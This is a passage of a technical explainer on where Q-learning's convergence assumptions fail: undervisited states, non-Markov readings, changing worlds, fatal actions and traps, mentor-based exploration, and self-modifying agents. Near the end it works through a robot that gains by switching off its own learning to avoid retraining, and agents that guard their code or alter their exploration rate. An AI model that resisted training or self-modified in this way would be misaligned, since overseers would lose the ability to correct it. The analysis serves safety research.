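Q-learning does worse than this limit. Li and colleagues constructed a task with four states on which it needs a number of steps proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, up to logarithmic factors. It needs this many because the maximum in its target, taken here over two actions with identical effects, overestimates their value. Algorithms that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them avoid the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), but they still need samples in proportion to the number of state-action pairs.

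A newer result improves only the second term of the single-stream bound. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, replaced it with h, the longest expected time to get from one state-action pair to another (calculated for the agent's path run backwards). Peng also proved that no choice of learning rates can make up for a missing visit. In a task with two states and two actions, every true Q-value is 1/(1 − γ) and the table starts at zero. A pair that the agent has not tried keeps its estimate of zero, so the largest error stays at 1/(1 − γ). The probability that this is still the case after T steps is at least

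exp(−8T/h)

If h corresponds to a day of operation, there is at least a 72% chance that the largest error has not shrunk at all after an hour.

The lower bound of Chen and colleagues relies on hard tasks in which experience in one state reveals nothing about the others. A real arm behaves much the same in neighbouring positions, and a learner that exploits this similarity may need far fewer samples than the bound requires. A learner that uses a table cannot do so, because it treats two positions a millimetre apart as unrelated.

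### States that never recur

Visiting every state infinitely often also requires that states recur. A state that includes everything that affects the future must include the wear on the battery, the gears and the gripper. Wear only increases, so the arm never returns to exactly the same state. The agent can therefore update each state-action pair at most once, but the theorem requires the learning rates for each pair to add up to infinity.

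Sensor readings do recur, and an engineer can treat them as the state. But *PriPG-RL* (2026) points out that when several hidden states can produce the same reading, the sequence of readings is not Markov in general. Earlier readings may then help predict what comes next.

Kara and Yüksel proved that Q-learning can still converge. Their theorem uses a learning rate of about 1/n on the nth visit to each combination of reading and action. It assumes that every combination keeps occurring and that long-run averages of the costs and of the next readings converge. This replaces the standard proof's assumption that the noise in each target has mean zero given the agent's whole history. The table then converges with probability one to the optimal Q-values of an averaged MDP, in which the probability of each next reading is its long-run frequency after the current reading and action.

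One example is a machine that is either working or broken. At each step the agent can pay 1 to attempt a repair, and each step with a broken machine costs 1.5. The machine also has a hidden fault that comes and goes, and while the fault is active, the machine will be broken at the next step whatever the agent does. An active fault persists with probability 60%, and an inactive one becomes active with probability 10%. The agent sees only whether the machine is working.

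If the agent attempts repairs at random half of the time, the fault is active in about 47% of the steps on which the machine is broken. Q-learning therefore converges to the values for a machine whose repairs succeed 53% of the time, and the best policy for that machine is to attempt a repair whenever it is broken. On the real machine, a repair attempted right after a breakdown succeeds only 40% of the time, because the fault is probably still active. An agent that remembers the previous reading learns to wait one step before attempting a repair. In simulations, its discounted cost was about 1.59, versus 1.66 for the agent without memory.

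The averaged MDP depends on how the agent explores. By the same calculation, an agent that attempts repairs on 10% of the steps with a broken machine would learn that repairs succeed 73% of the time, because the fault has often cleared by the time it tries one. An agent that attempts repairs on 90% of those steps would learn a success rate of 42%. Both tables converge, and each is correct about the long-run frequencies its agent experienced. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) similarly proves that Q-learning on observations converges to the optimal values of an MDP defined partly by the exploration policy.

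*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) identifies a further limitation of the greedy policy from such a table: it applies the same rule at every time step. Suppose a robot has to turn left at one junction and right at the next, and the two look identical. A policy that gives one fixed action for each reading gets one of the turns wrong, while a policy that alternates between left and right makes both turns correctly.

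More memory reduces the problem. Kara and Yüksel bound the loss from using a fixed window of recent readings and actions, and the bound shrinks if a longer window makes the agent's earlier beliefs about the hidden state matter less. But a longer window also increases the number of histories the agent must learn from. Ten successive readings from a sensor with 1,000 possible values can form 10³⁰ histories, and the agent would have to experience every one that can occur repeatedly.

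### A world that keeps changing

Transition probabilities change as floors get slippery, parts wear and people rearrange rooms, so long-run averages may never settle. An agent then needs continual learning, meaning it keeps learning for as long as it operates. The learning rates that guarantee convergence in a fixed MDP shrink toward zero, which makes the agent adapt to these changes more and more slowly.

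Suppose a robot estimates the probability that docking succeeds, using a learning rate of 1/n on the nth attempt. Its estimate is then the average of all its results. For the first 10,000 attempts the true probability is 80%, and then a worn connector reduces it to 50%. After another 10,000 attempts, the estimate is still about 65%. The robot needs 90,000 attempts after the change to get within three percentage points of the true probability.

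With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the estimate gets that close after 22 attempts on average, but it keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of more than 11 points. A rate of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 3.5 points, but the estimate then takes 230 attempts to get as close. The best compromise between speed and noise depends on how fast the world changes.

If the world changes only a few times, the convergence theorem still applies after the last change. The remaining learning rates add up to infinity, so the table eventually approaches the new Q-values, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. If the world keeps changing, the table has no fixed values to approach. The Robbins-Monro conditions also require the learning rates to shrink towards zero, so a later change takes more visits to correct than an equal change would have taken earlier.

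Theorists nonetheless prefer decreasing learning rates. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Asynchronous Q-learning under Diminishing Step-Size from Control-Theoretic View*, Lim and Lee (2022) prove that with suitable decreasing rates the error shrinks roughly as √(log k / k) after k steps, and they note that a constant rate leaves a bias in the final estimates. Their analysis assumes that the transition probabilities never change. An agent in a changing world may do better with a constant rate, despite the bias.

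After long training on changing data, a neural network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause involves a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If earlier training has pushed a unit's input below zero for all the data it now receives, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so raising the learning rate does nothing. Engineers can reset such units, but they have to intervene in the learning process to do so. A table does not have this problem, because at a given learning rate an entry responds to its millionth update exactly as it did to its first.

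### How robots learn in about an hour

Despite this arithmetic, robots do learn useful skills by reinforcement learning, often in about an hour. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested a method called PACT on a real six-joint arm in five tasks: pressing, insertion, picking, picking and placing, and assembly. A person could take over the arm during training. Compared with a leading earlier method, PACT raised the average success rate from 58.0% to 82.5% and cut the average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes.

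With 100 positions per joint, that arm has 10¹² configurations. Even at 100 steps a second, it could visit at most one in 2.6 million of them in 63 minutes. An agent can therefore learn a useful skill without visiting every state infinitely often, and the convergence theorem cannot explain the arm's success.

Human help explains much of this. With PACT, a person was in control for an average of 32.3% of the steps, down from 47.1% with the earlier method. These corrections steer the arm back towards useful states, so it spends less time in others. The person can also stop a movement before it causes damage.

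Demonstrations serve a similar purpose before trial and error starts. In the *Res-HIL* (2026) experiments, people first recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, which took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole, 45 for inserting a vent and 60 for handling a cable. The agent then learned corrections to an existing policy, a method called residual reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated each online training run three times and tested the policies on the same 50 randomized starting arrangements per task. At each test, success rates differed by at most four percentage points between runs, and they reached 100% in some tests.

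A demonstration is especially useful when the reward comes only after many correct moves in a row. In the chain of Agarwal and colleagues, where the gradient almost vanishes, one successful demonstration would show the agent the whole route. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents AutoSERL, a system that uses a single demonstration and replaces human interventions with automatic ones. On five of six real tasks, it reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, an established method that relies on human corrections. In that comparison, however, the researchers reset the scene to the same arrangement before each attempt. This removes most of the states that the arm would otherwise have to learn about, so 100% is a weaker result here than in the randomized tests of *Res-HIL*.

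Pretraining gives an agent knowledge from outside its task. In *OHP-RL* (2026), a Franka arm learned to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag, with a reward only for success. It processed images from three cameras with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A human supervisor could override the arm at any moment with a hand-held controller. Some systems also pretrain the policy itself. *E2HiL* (2026) describes one called ConRFT, which starts with imitation and an offline form of Q-learning, then fine-tunes a model that takes in images and instructions and outputs actions.

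A network generalizes from one image to similar ones, whether or not it is pretrained. Because neighbouring states of a real task resemble each other, this generalization can let the network avoid the lower bound, but it also puts the network outside the tabular theorems. Language models depend on both pretraining and generalization. Pretraining makes sensible text likely and most of the 10⁵⁰ ten-token sequences extremely unlikely, so reinforcement learning can improve the model while sampling a negligible share of them.

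The success rates also cover only the kinds of situation that the researchers chose to test, whereas a convergence theorem for Q-learning covers every state of the MDP, including those the agent will seldom see again. If a policy succeeds from all 50 starting arrangements drawn at random, its true failure rate on such arrangements could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The test doesn't measure the failure rate on other kinds of arrangement, such as those with a new object or different lighting.

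## Actions that cannot be undone

In some of the experiments where robot arms learned a skill in about an hour, a person could stop a dangerous movement. An agent that learns alone has no such protection, and infinite visitation requires it to keep trying every action in every state, including any that would destroy it.

Suppose a robot has ten actions, one of which always destroys it. At step t it picks an action at random with probability 1/t, and otherwise it takes an action it knows to be harmless. Its chance of dying at step t is then 1/(10t). These chances add up to infinity, so the robot is certain to die eventually. Its probability of surviving N steps is

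(1 − 1/10)(1 − 1/20) … (1 − 1/(10N)) ≈ 0.94 / N^0.1

This is about 24% for a million steps and 9% for 10¹⁰ steps, which take about three years at 100 steps a second.

If the probability of a random choice is 1/t² instead, the chances of death have a finite sum and the robot has an 84% chance of surviving forever. But it makes only 1.6 random choices on average in its whole life, so it will probably never try most of its actions.

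The Q-learning convergence theorem requires the robot to visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and no schedule of actions can do this when one action is fatal. If the robot never takes the fatal action, it never visits that pair. If it takes the action once, it can't visit any pair again. The theorem therefore does not apply to the robot.

The robot does not need an accurate Q-value for the fatal action as long as it never takes that action. But it has to explore to find out which actions are good, and exploring puts it at risk. In the corridor task, suppose that a staircase replaces the wall to the left of A and that a fall has a value of zero. A table of zeros is already correct about moving left from A, but it has no information about the charger, so the robot moves at random at first. On a dry floor, it has a three-in-four chance of falling down the stairs before it first docks.

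### Resets and communicating environments

In a simulator, the same robot would fall three times on average before its first success, but each fall would only end an episode. The program would then return the robot to A, and learning would continue. Over 10¹⁰ simulated steps, the robot with ten actions would die only about 2.4 times on average. With resets, an agent can take a fatal action infinitely often, so infinite visitation is possible again. The start distributions in the policy-gradient guarantees also depend on resets.

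*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that some theorems about episodes do not include a reset. They compare the agent's performance in each episode with the best it could have done from the state where earlier episodes left it. An agent that wrecked itself in the first episode is therefore not penalized in later ones, because no policy could do better from that state. Kosoy also doubts that simulation is always a substitute, since a simulator may leave out physical details that matter for a spacecraft or a surgical operation.

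Outside a simulator, a person usually has to reset the environment. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot retrieve it. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if it enters one. In simulated control tasks it needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods, but it still depends on somebody being able to repair the damage.

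Other theorems avoid the need for resets by assuming a communicating environment, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Many papers call this assumption ergodicity. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) reserves that word for a stronger condition, that every policy eventually reaches every state. If a docked robot goes straight back to A, the original corridor is communicating. It is still not ergodic in the stricter sense, because a robot that always moves left never reaches C.

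Jaksch, Ortner and Auer measure how costly a mistake can be by the diameter D. For each pair of states, take the expected number of steps from the first to the second under the fastest policy. The diameter is the largest of these numbers, and in a finite MDP it is finite exactly when the environment is communicating. They proved a bound on regret, which is the shortfall in total reward compared with an optimal policy. For their algorithm UCRL2, in a task with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is at most

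34 D S √(A T log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step goes to zero. Such regret is called sublinear.

A robot that somebody always repairs when it breaks satisfies the assumption, but the repair time counts towards the diameter D. If a repair takes a day, then at 100 steps a second D is at least 8.64 million. Even with only three states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above the largest possible regret for about 24 billion years. The real regret may be much lower, but some dependence on D is unavoidable, because Jaksch and colleagues also proved that any algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 √(DSAT) on some tasks.

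If nobody repairs the robot, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The single-stream bound for Q-learning by Li, Cai and colleagues also becomes infinite, because it divides by the share of steps spent on the least-visited state-action pair, which is zero once the agent is stuck in a trap.

### What a trap does to the guarantees

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. No algorithm can always avoid traps, as two small environments show. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while action b leads to a state where the reward is always 0. In the second, a and b are swapped. An agent that knows only that it is in one of the two has no evidence about which when it first acts. However it chooses, it has at least a one-half probability of entering the trap immediately in at least one of the environments.

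An agent cannot safely learn whether an action is fatal if the only way to find out is to take it. A guarantee that covers both an environment where the action is fatal and one where it is harmless therefore has to rely on something besides the agent's own trials.

Q-learning with fading exploration will normally find the traps in its environment. Under the exploration rule of Singh and colleagues, an agent in a finite MDP with no resets must end up in a set of states that no action leads out of, because it keeps trying every action in any state that keeps recurring. If the environment is communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, this set is the whole environment. Otherwise, it may be a rewarding region or a trap, such as the bottom of the stairs for a robot that cannot climb them, and the exploration rule does not distinguish between the two.

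Results for non-communicating environments need careful reading. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) deals with states that an agent can never enter. In the mountain car task, for example, the state space usually includes every combination of position and speed, though the car cannot physically reach some of them. UCRL2 treats a state it has never seen as if it might give the maximum reward, so it keeps trying to reach these states, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

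TUCRL, an algorithm by Fruit and colleagues, rules out a transition to an unseen state after enough failed attempts. In a task with 100 state-action pairs, after a million steps, it does this once it has tried a pair about 100 times without reaching the state. The threshold rises over time, so TUCRL periodically reconsiders transitions it has ruled out. Its regret is sublinear without any prior knowledge of which states are reachable. However, the theorem assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which excludes environments with traps.

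### Curiosity killed or incapacitated the cat

A real environment may also be far less regular than an MDP with few states. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents in any computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any accuracy. Such an environment may depend on the whole history of actions and observations, may never repeat a state, and does not reset.

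They asked what happens to an agent that is guaranteed to end up acting optimally. Let h be the history up to step t, and let V^π(h) be the expected discounted reward from then on under the agent's policy π, scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward for ever. V∗(h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve after the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

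V∗(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability one.

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first t steps goes to zero with probability one as t grows. Suppose one action pays off two-thirds of the time and another one-third of the time. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better action must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent only has to choose the better action on a share of steps that approaches 100%. The weakly optimal agent may still choose the worse action for stretches of time, as long as those stretches become rare enough.

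The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's value eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1. This assumption is called No Heaven. Individual rewards may still reach the maximum infinitely often, because the assumption excludes only near-maximal reward over most of the period that matters under the agent's discounting.

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if there are

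- a situation that a program can recognise and that keeps recurring for ever
- a computable plan lasting some fixed number of steps
- a fixed probability ε > 0 such that following the plan from that situation causes the event with at least that probability.

Cohen and colleagues proved that if the environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The same holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents under a stricter definition of "accessible", which requires the event to be within reach on a positive share of all steps.

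The title comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent is destroyed", which happens if it remains accessible. If it becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

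The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose it carries out some dangerous plan only four times, although the opportunity keeps recurring. Consider a second environment that behaves identically until the fifth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable, and the agent's experience is the same in both because it never makes a fifth attempt. In the second environment, the optimal value is 1 at every opportunity, while the agent's value stays below 1 by at least a fixed margin. This gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee that the agent is optimal in every computable environment.

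The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability 0.1%, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000, and zero chance of surviving infinitely many.

The agent's destruction or incapacity does not contradict its optimality, because the definition compares policies only after the same history. A robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs earns nothing, but the best possible policy would also earn nothing from there, so the robot counts as acting optimally. A regret bound for a communicating environment is more demanding, since it compares the agent with a policy that acted well from the start. The theorem shows that even the weaker standard leads to destruction or incapacity.

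### How far the theorem reaches

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed a theoretical agent that meets the standard. The agent, called Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more. It starts with a probability for every computable environment and updates all of them, which no physical computer could do exactly. Agents that people train in practice, such as a robot running PPO, have no guarantee of success in every computable environment, so the theorem does not imply that they will destroy themselves.

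The proof depends on the range of environments. If a designer can rule out the possibility that the fifth jump down a staircase brings endless reward, the agent has no reason to keep jumping. Cohen and colleagues say their result applies to any agent that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. But that condition alone is not enough, as they show in discussing AIXI, an idealised agent that gives every computable environment some probability and maximises expected reward. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring.

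In a simplified example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between two actions. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that this change never comes. At the start, trying action 1 once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 102/103 sure that the change will never come. Another try would then be worth at most about 0.455, so the agent chooses action 0 from then on. If the change comes at step 101, the agent never finds out and earns half of what it could have. An agent that accepts the risk of missing a better reward can also leave a dangerous action untried.

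A second limitation of the theorem is that, like the convergence theorem for Q-learning, it gives no timescale. If the robot in the survival calculation had 1,000 actions and only one were fatal, it would still be certain to die eventually, but its chance of surviving 10¹⁰ steps would be about 98%.

Incapacity can also be harmless. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. Similarly, engineers might bolt a robot arm to a bench and limit its force so that no sequence of commands can damage it, while still letting it do its job. The theorem is more worrying for an agent that has to act in many uncontrolled places, where nobody can remove every danger beforehand.

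### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In response to their own theorem, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. Mentee keeps probabilities for possible environments and mentor policies. At each step it estimates how much watching the mentor for a while would change its beliefs, and the larger the change, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs.

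The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor provably goes to zero, because Mentee begins with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. Mentee's value also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both results hold with probability one. The proofs assume that Mentee's initial list of possibilities includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its planning horizon does not keep growing.

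The guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over after the same history, so it would hold even if Mentee were already in a trap. It therefore does not ensure that Mentee will survive. Mentee's exploration is safe only if the mentor is safe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could destroy itself while exploiting mistaken beliefs.

They tested a simplified version on a 10 × 10 grid, with a 20% chance of a trap in each cell. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 units of reward on every step from then on, while a reward dispenser gave 1 unit with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.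 The test favoured Mentee because the mentor never made a fatal mistake and its policy was among the possibilities that Mentee considered.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee under narrower assumptions. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a finite MDP and an advisor's policy, and one of them is true. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state it takes the best long-term action with more than some minimum probability. The advisor need not be skilful, and in a task without traps, one that acts at random would meet both conditions.

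The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor choose the action for that step.

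Kosoy proved that the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4) as the discount factor γ approaches 1, while the number of delegations grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). An agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead has a regret bound ten times smaller and asks for about ten times as much help. Regret is measured against a policy that is optimal from the start, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap.

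The weakness is that the regret bound contains a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. Ignoring the other factors, the bound is therefore informative only when the agent looks more than N⁶ steps ahead. For ten hypotheses, that is a million steps, or under three hours at 100 steps a second. For 1,000 hypotheses, it is 10¹⁸ steps, or more than 300 million years at the same rate.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

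A robot with continuous joint angles may never see the same state twice, so it has to decide when advice from one state still applies in another. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) address this by assuming local generalization. Under this assumption, if an agent in state s does what the mentor would do in a nearby state s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two states.

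Even this assumption is not enough. "Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides a line of possible states into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. Each wrong action carries only a tiny risk, but the risks add up. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times on average. An agent that asks for help in very few sections has to guess on nearly every step, so it is wrong about half a million times and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

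The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent then follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks for help when the current state is too far from any state where the mentor has shown it the action it would take. As the planned number of steps T grows, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero.

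In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended this from safety to reward. Their environment is an MDP that may have infinitely many states, contains actions with permanent effects and never resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate path. If the mentor reaches a good region and the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret includes the difference in their rewards at every later step.

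The proof balances the number of wrong actions against the possible effect of each. If states have n dimensions, the number of wrong actions grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)). The agent asks for help at shorter and shorter distances, so the possible effect of one wrong action shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+2)). The total risk of leaving the mentor's path is the product of the two, which shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Leaving the path can reduce reward by at most T, so the average regret per step goes to zero at the same rate. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks at least as fast.

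In one dimension, halving these bounds takes 16 times as many steps. For a robot arm described by seven joint positions and seven speeds, n is 14, and halving the bounds takes 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as many. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no one has built one. The agent must also observe the full state and know the class of policies that contains the mentor's. Unlike Kosoy's agent, theirs is not guaranteed to outperform a poor mentor.

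### Exploring with a learned model

An agent without a mentor might explore only where it is confident that it cannot cause permanent harm. A diner can order an unfamiliar dish unsure whether it will taste good but nearly certain that it is not poisonous. Similarly, an agent could use a learned model of its environment to separate uncertainty about reward from uncertainty about survival. Cohen and colleagues list some such methods, which permit only actions that will probably let the agent return to its current state or lead to states similar to ones it has already observed.

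Such an agent's safety depends on its model being right about actions it has never tried. In Kosoy's pair of environments, the agent could not identify the trap from its own experience before the first step. The diner is confident because other people have eaten in restaurants, and a robot needs a comparable source of information, such as a physics simulator, recorded data or rules written by engineers.

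Plaut and colleagues describe two algorithms guaranteed to satisfy safety constraints that are initially unknown. Both need a policy known in advance to be safe with some margin, periodic resets, and direct observations of the safety costs.

An agent that takes only actions it knows to be harmless gives up infinite visitation, and so loses the guarantee of finding the optimal policy. In the task with ten actions, it might keep to the one action it knows to be harmless. If another harmless action gave twice the reward, the agent would never find out, but it would still be running after 10¹⁰ steps.

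## Agents that can change their own learning rate

An agent that can write to the part of its memory that holds its learning rate can stop learning, even if it survives and keeps exploring. Suppose an estimate starts at 0, every target is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after 20 updates the estimate is 8.78. If the agent then sets the rate to zero, the estimate will still be 8.78 after a billion more visits.

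The damage depends on when learning stops. When the corridor robot drives straight to the charger on a dry floor with a learning rate of 0.5, both of its entries for A are still 0 after two episodes. If learning stops there and the robot breaks ties by moving left, it will push against the wall forever once it acts greedily. One episode later, the entry for moving right in A is about 10.1. The true value is 81, but 10.1 exceeds the 0 for moving left, so the robot will act optimally if learning stops at that point.

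Engineers often reduce the learning rate to zero on purpose. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) trained one of its agents for a million steps with a rate that fell steadily to zero over the first 900,000. An engineer can check that the policy is good before freezing it, but an agent that happens to freeze its own learning may do so at any stage.

### Which condition fails

Tsitsiklis's version of the Q-learning theorem lets the learning rates depend on past experience, so an agent may choose its own rates as long as they meet the Robbins-Monro conditions.

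For example, suppose that on the nth visit to a pair the agent may use any rate between 0.5/(n + 1) and 2/(n + 1). For any choice of rates in this range, the sum is infinite if the visits never end, and the sum of squares is at most 2.58. Tsitsiklis requires a single constant that bounds the sum of squares in every run, and 2.58 meets this requirement. If the agent tries every pair infinitely often, its table converges.

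The conditions also allow a rate of zero. In Tsitsiklis's formulation, every state-action pair has a rate at every step, and the rate is zero for each pair that the agent is not updating. A robot that learns nothing for a million steps and then resumes its schedule still meets the conditions. If the rate stays at zero permanently, the sum of the rates is finite and the theorem no longer applies. The table then stops changing, as it would if the robot never visited any pair again.

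The timing can also bias the frozen estimate. Suppose an agent estimates the probability that a fair coin lands heads, using a rate of 1/n at toss n, so that its estimate is the share of heads so far. It sets the rate to zero as soon as that share exceeds one half. This eventually happens with probability one, and the frozen estimate is π/4 on average, or about 0.785. Half of the time the first toss is heads, and the estimate freezes at 1. The agent chooses every rate before it sees the next toss, so the noise in each target still has mean zero. It violates only the condition that the rates sum to infinity.

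### A switch that turns learning off

Suppose the corridor robot has a third action in every cell, a switch that permanently sets the learning rate to zero and leaves the robot where it is. As with a fatal action, a robot that never stops exploring will eventually press it. A robot that starts with a table of zeros and picks among the three actions at random has a 12-in-13 chance of pressing the switch before it first docks. If it does, every entry in the table stays at zero, even if the robot later reaches the charger.

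The usual resets do not help, because carrying the robot back to A restores its position but not its learning rate. A simulated robot can fall down the stairs any number of times and learn from each fall, but its learning ends the first time it presses this switch.

The robot also cannot learn to avoid the switch. If the switch works immediately, the learning rate is already zero when the robot updates the entry for pressing it, so that entry keeps its initial value no matter how much the robot loses by pressing.

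If a supervisor or a timer restores the rate, learning resumes, and the rates can again have an infinite sum, depending on how long the interruptions last. Suppose the robot uses a shared schedule of 1/t at step t and learns only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes infinitely many updates, but the rates add up to 1, so even if every update goes to the same entry, 29% of the initial error remains. Setting the rate from a separate count of effective updates for each pair solves this problem. The supervisor must also make sure that no pair comes up only while learning is off.

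Even then, Q-learning does not lower the value of pressing the switch for stopping learning. If the learning rate is restored in time for the robot to learn about the switch, pressing it in C has a Q-value of 0.9 × 100 = 90, the same as any other action that wastes a step. This is because the Bellman equation defines Q-values as if the robot acts optimally from the next step on, and a robot that already acts optimally loses nothing when it stops learning.

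### Why an agent would use it

Q-learning is model-free, so the agent stores values but no predictions of what its actions will do. It has no representation of its own updates, so it cannot press the switch in order to prevent one. It could press the switch by accident while exploring, or learn to press it if doing so earned reward and somebody kept restoring the learning rate.

Leike and colleagues built a similar test, with the exploration rate in place of the learning rate. In their "whisky and gold" task, an agent on a small grid loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode. It can also earn 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so most of its moves are random. A deep Q-learning agent learned to drink the whisky and scored worse as a result. The same agent with SARSA's update rule learned to walk around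 the flask.

Q-learning computes its targets as if the agent will go straight to the gold after drinking, while SARSA's targets include the random moves it actually makes. Leike and colleagues note that the Q-learning agent also soon avoids the whisky if its targets use three steps of real reward instead of one. But both remedies depend on the agent still learning after the drink, so neither would protect it from a switch that permanently sets the learning rate to zero.

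Later papers have adapted the task. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), the whisky replaces 90% of the agent's chosen actions with random ones but doesn't change its settings. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents built on language models using the original idea, a drink that raises the exploration rate.

An agent that plans with a model of its own training could have a reason to stop learning. Suppose a delivery robot's current values give 1 point for each step it spends serving the hospital. It predicts that after 100 more steps, training will have made it serve the airport instead, which is worth nothing by those values. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, continuing to learn is worth about 63 points, while switching off its learning is worth 100 if it can keep serving the hospital equally well. If it would earn only 0.6 points per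 step without further training, switching off is worth 60, so it does better to keep learning.

This reasoning applies only to an agent that can predict its own updates, judges their results by its present values, and can change its learning rate. An agent could also resist training without changing its learning rate.

### Agents that are part of their environment

Leike and colleagues call the MDP's separation of agent and environment a "dualistic" assumption. This assumption is false for real agents, because the computer that runs an agent's program is part of the environment.

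In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau replaced this assumption with a model in which the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. Each action includes the code the agent proposes to run next, and the environment's response includes the code that actually runs.

One of their agents has the sole aim of keeping its original code. They argue that in some environments it will stop exploring. Suppose the agent thinks action 0 is likely to delete its code for one step, while action 1 is safe. Once that probability is high enough, the agent protects its code by never taking action 0 again. This violates infinite visitation, and the agent will not find out if action 0 later becomes harmless.

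An agent stores its learning rate in memory, along with its table of Q-values. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studied agents whose memory the environment can alter, and showed that in some environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. In a finite MDP, by contrast, at least one optimal policy takes a fixed action in each state. A companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), proposed a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment runs and can modify.

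Which agents would choose to modify themselves? Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, answered this for a model in which each action has two parts. One part is a move in the world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the latest reward is one possible score. The paper compares three kinds of agent:

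| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Current or future | Seeks it |
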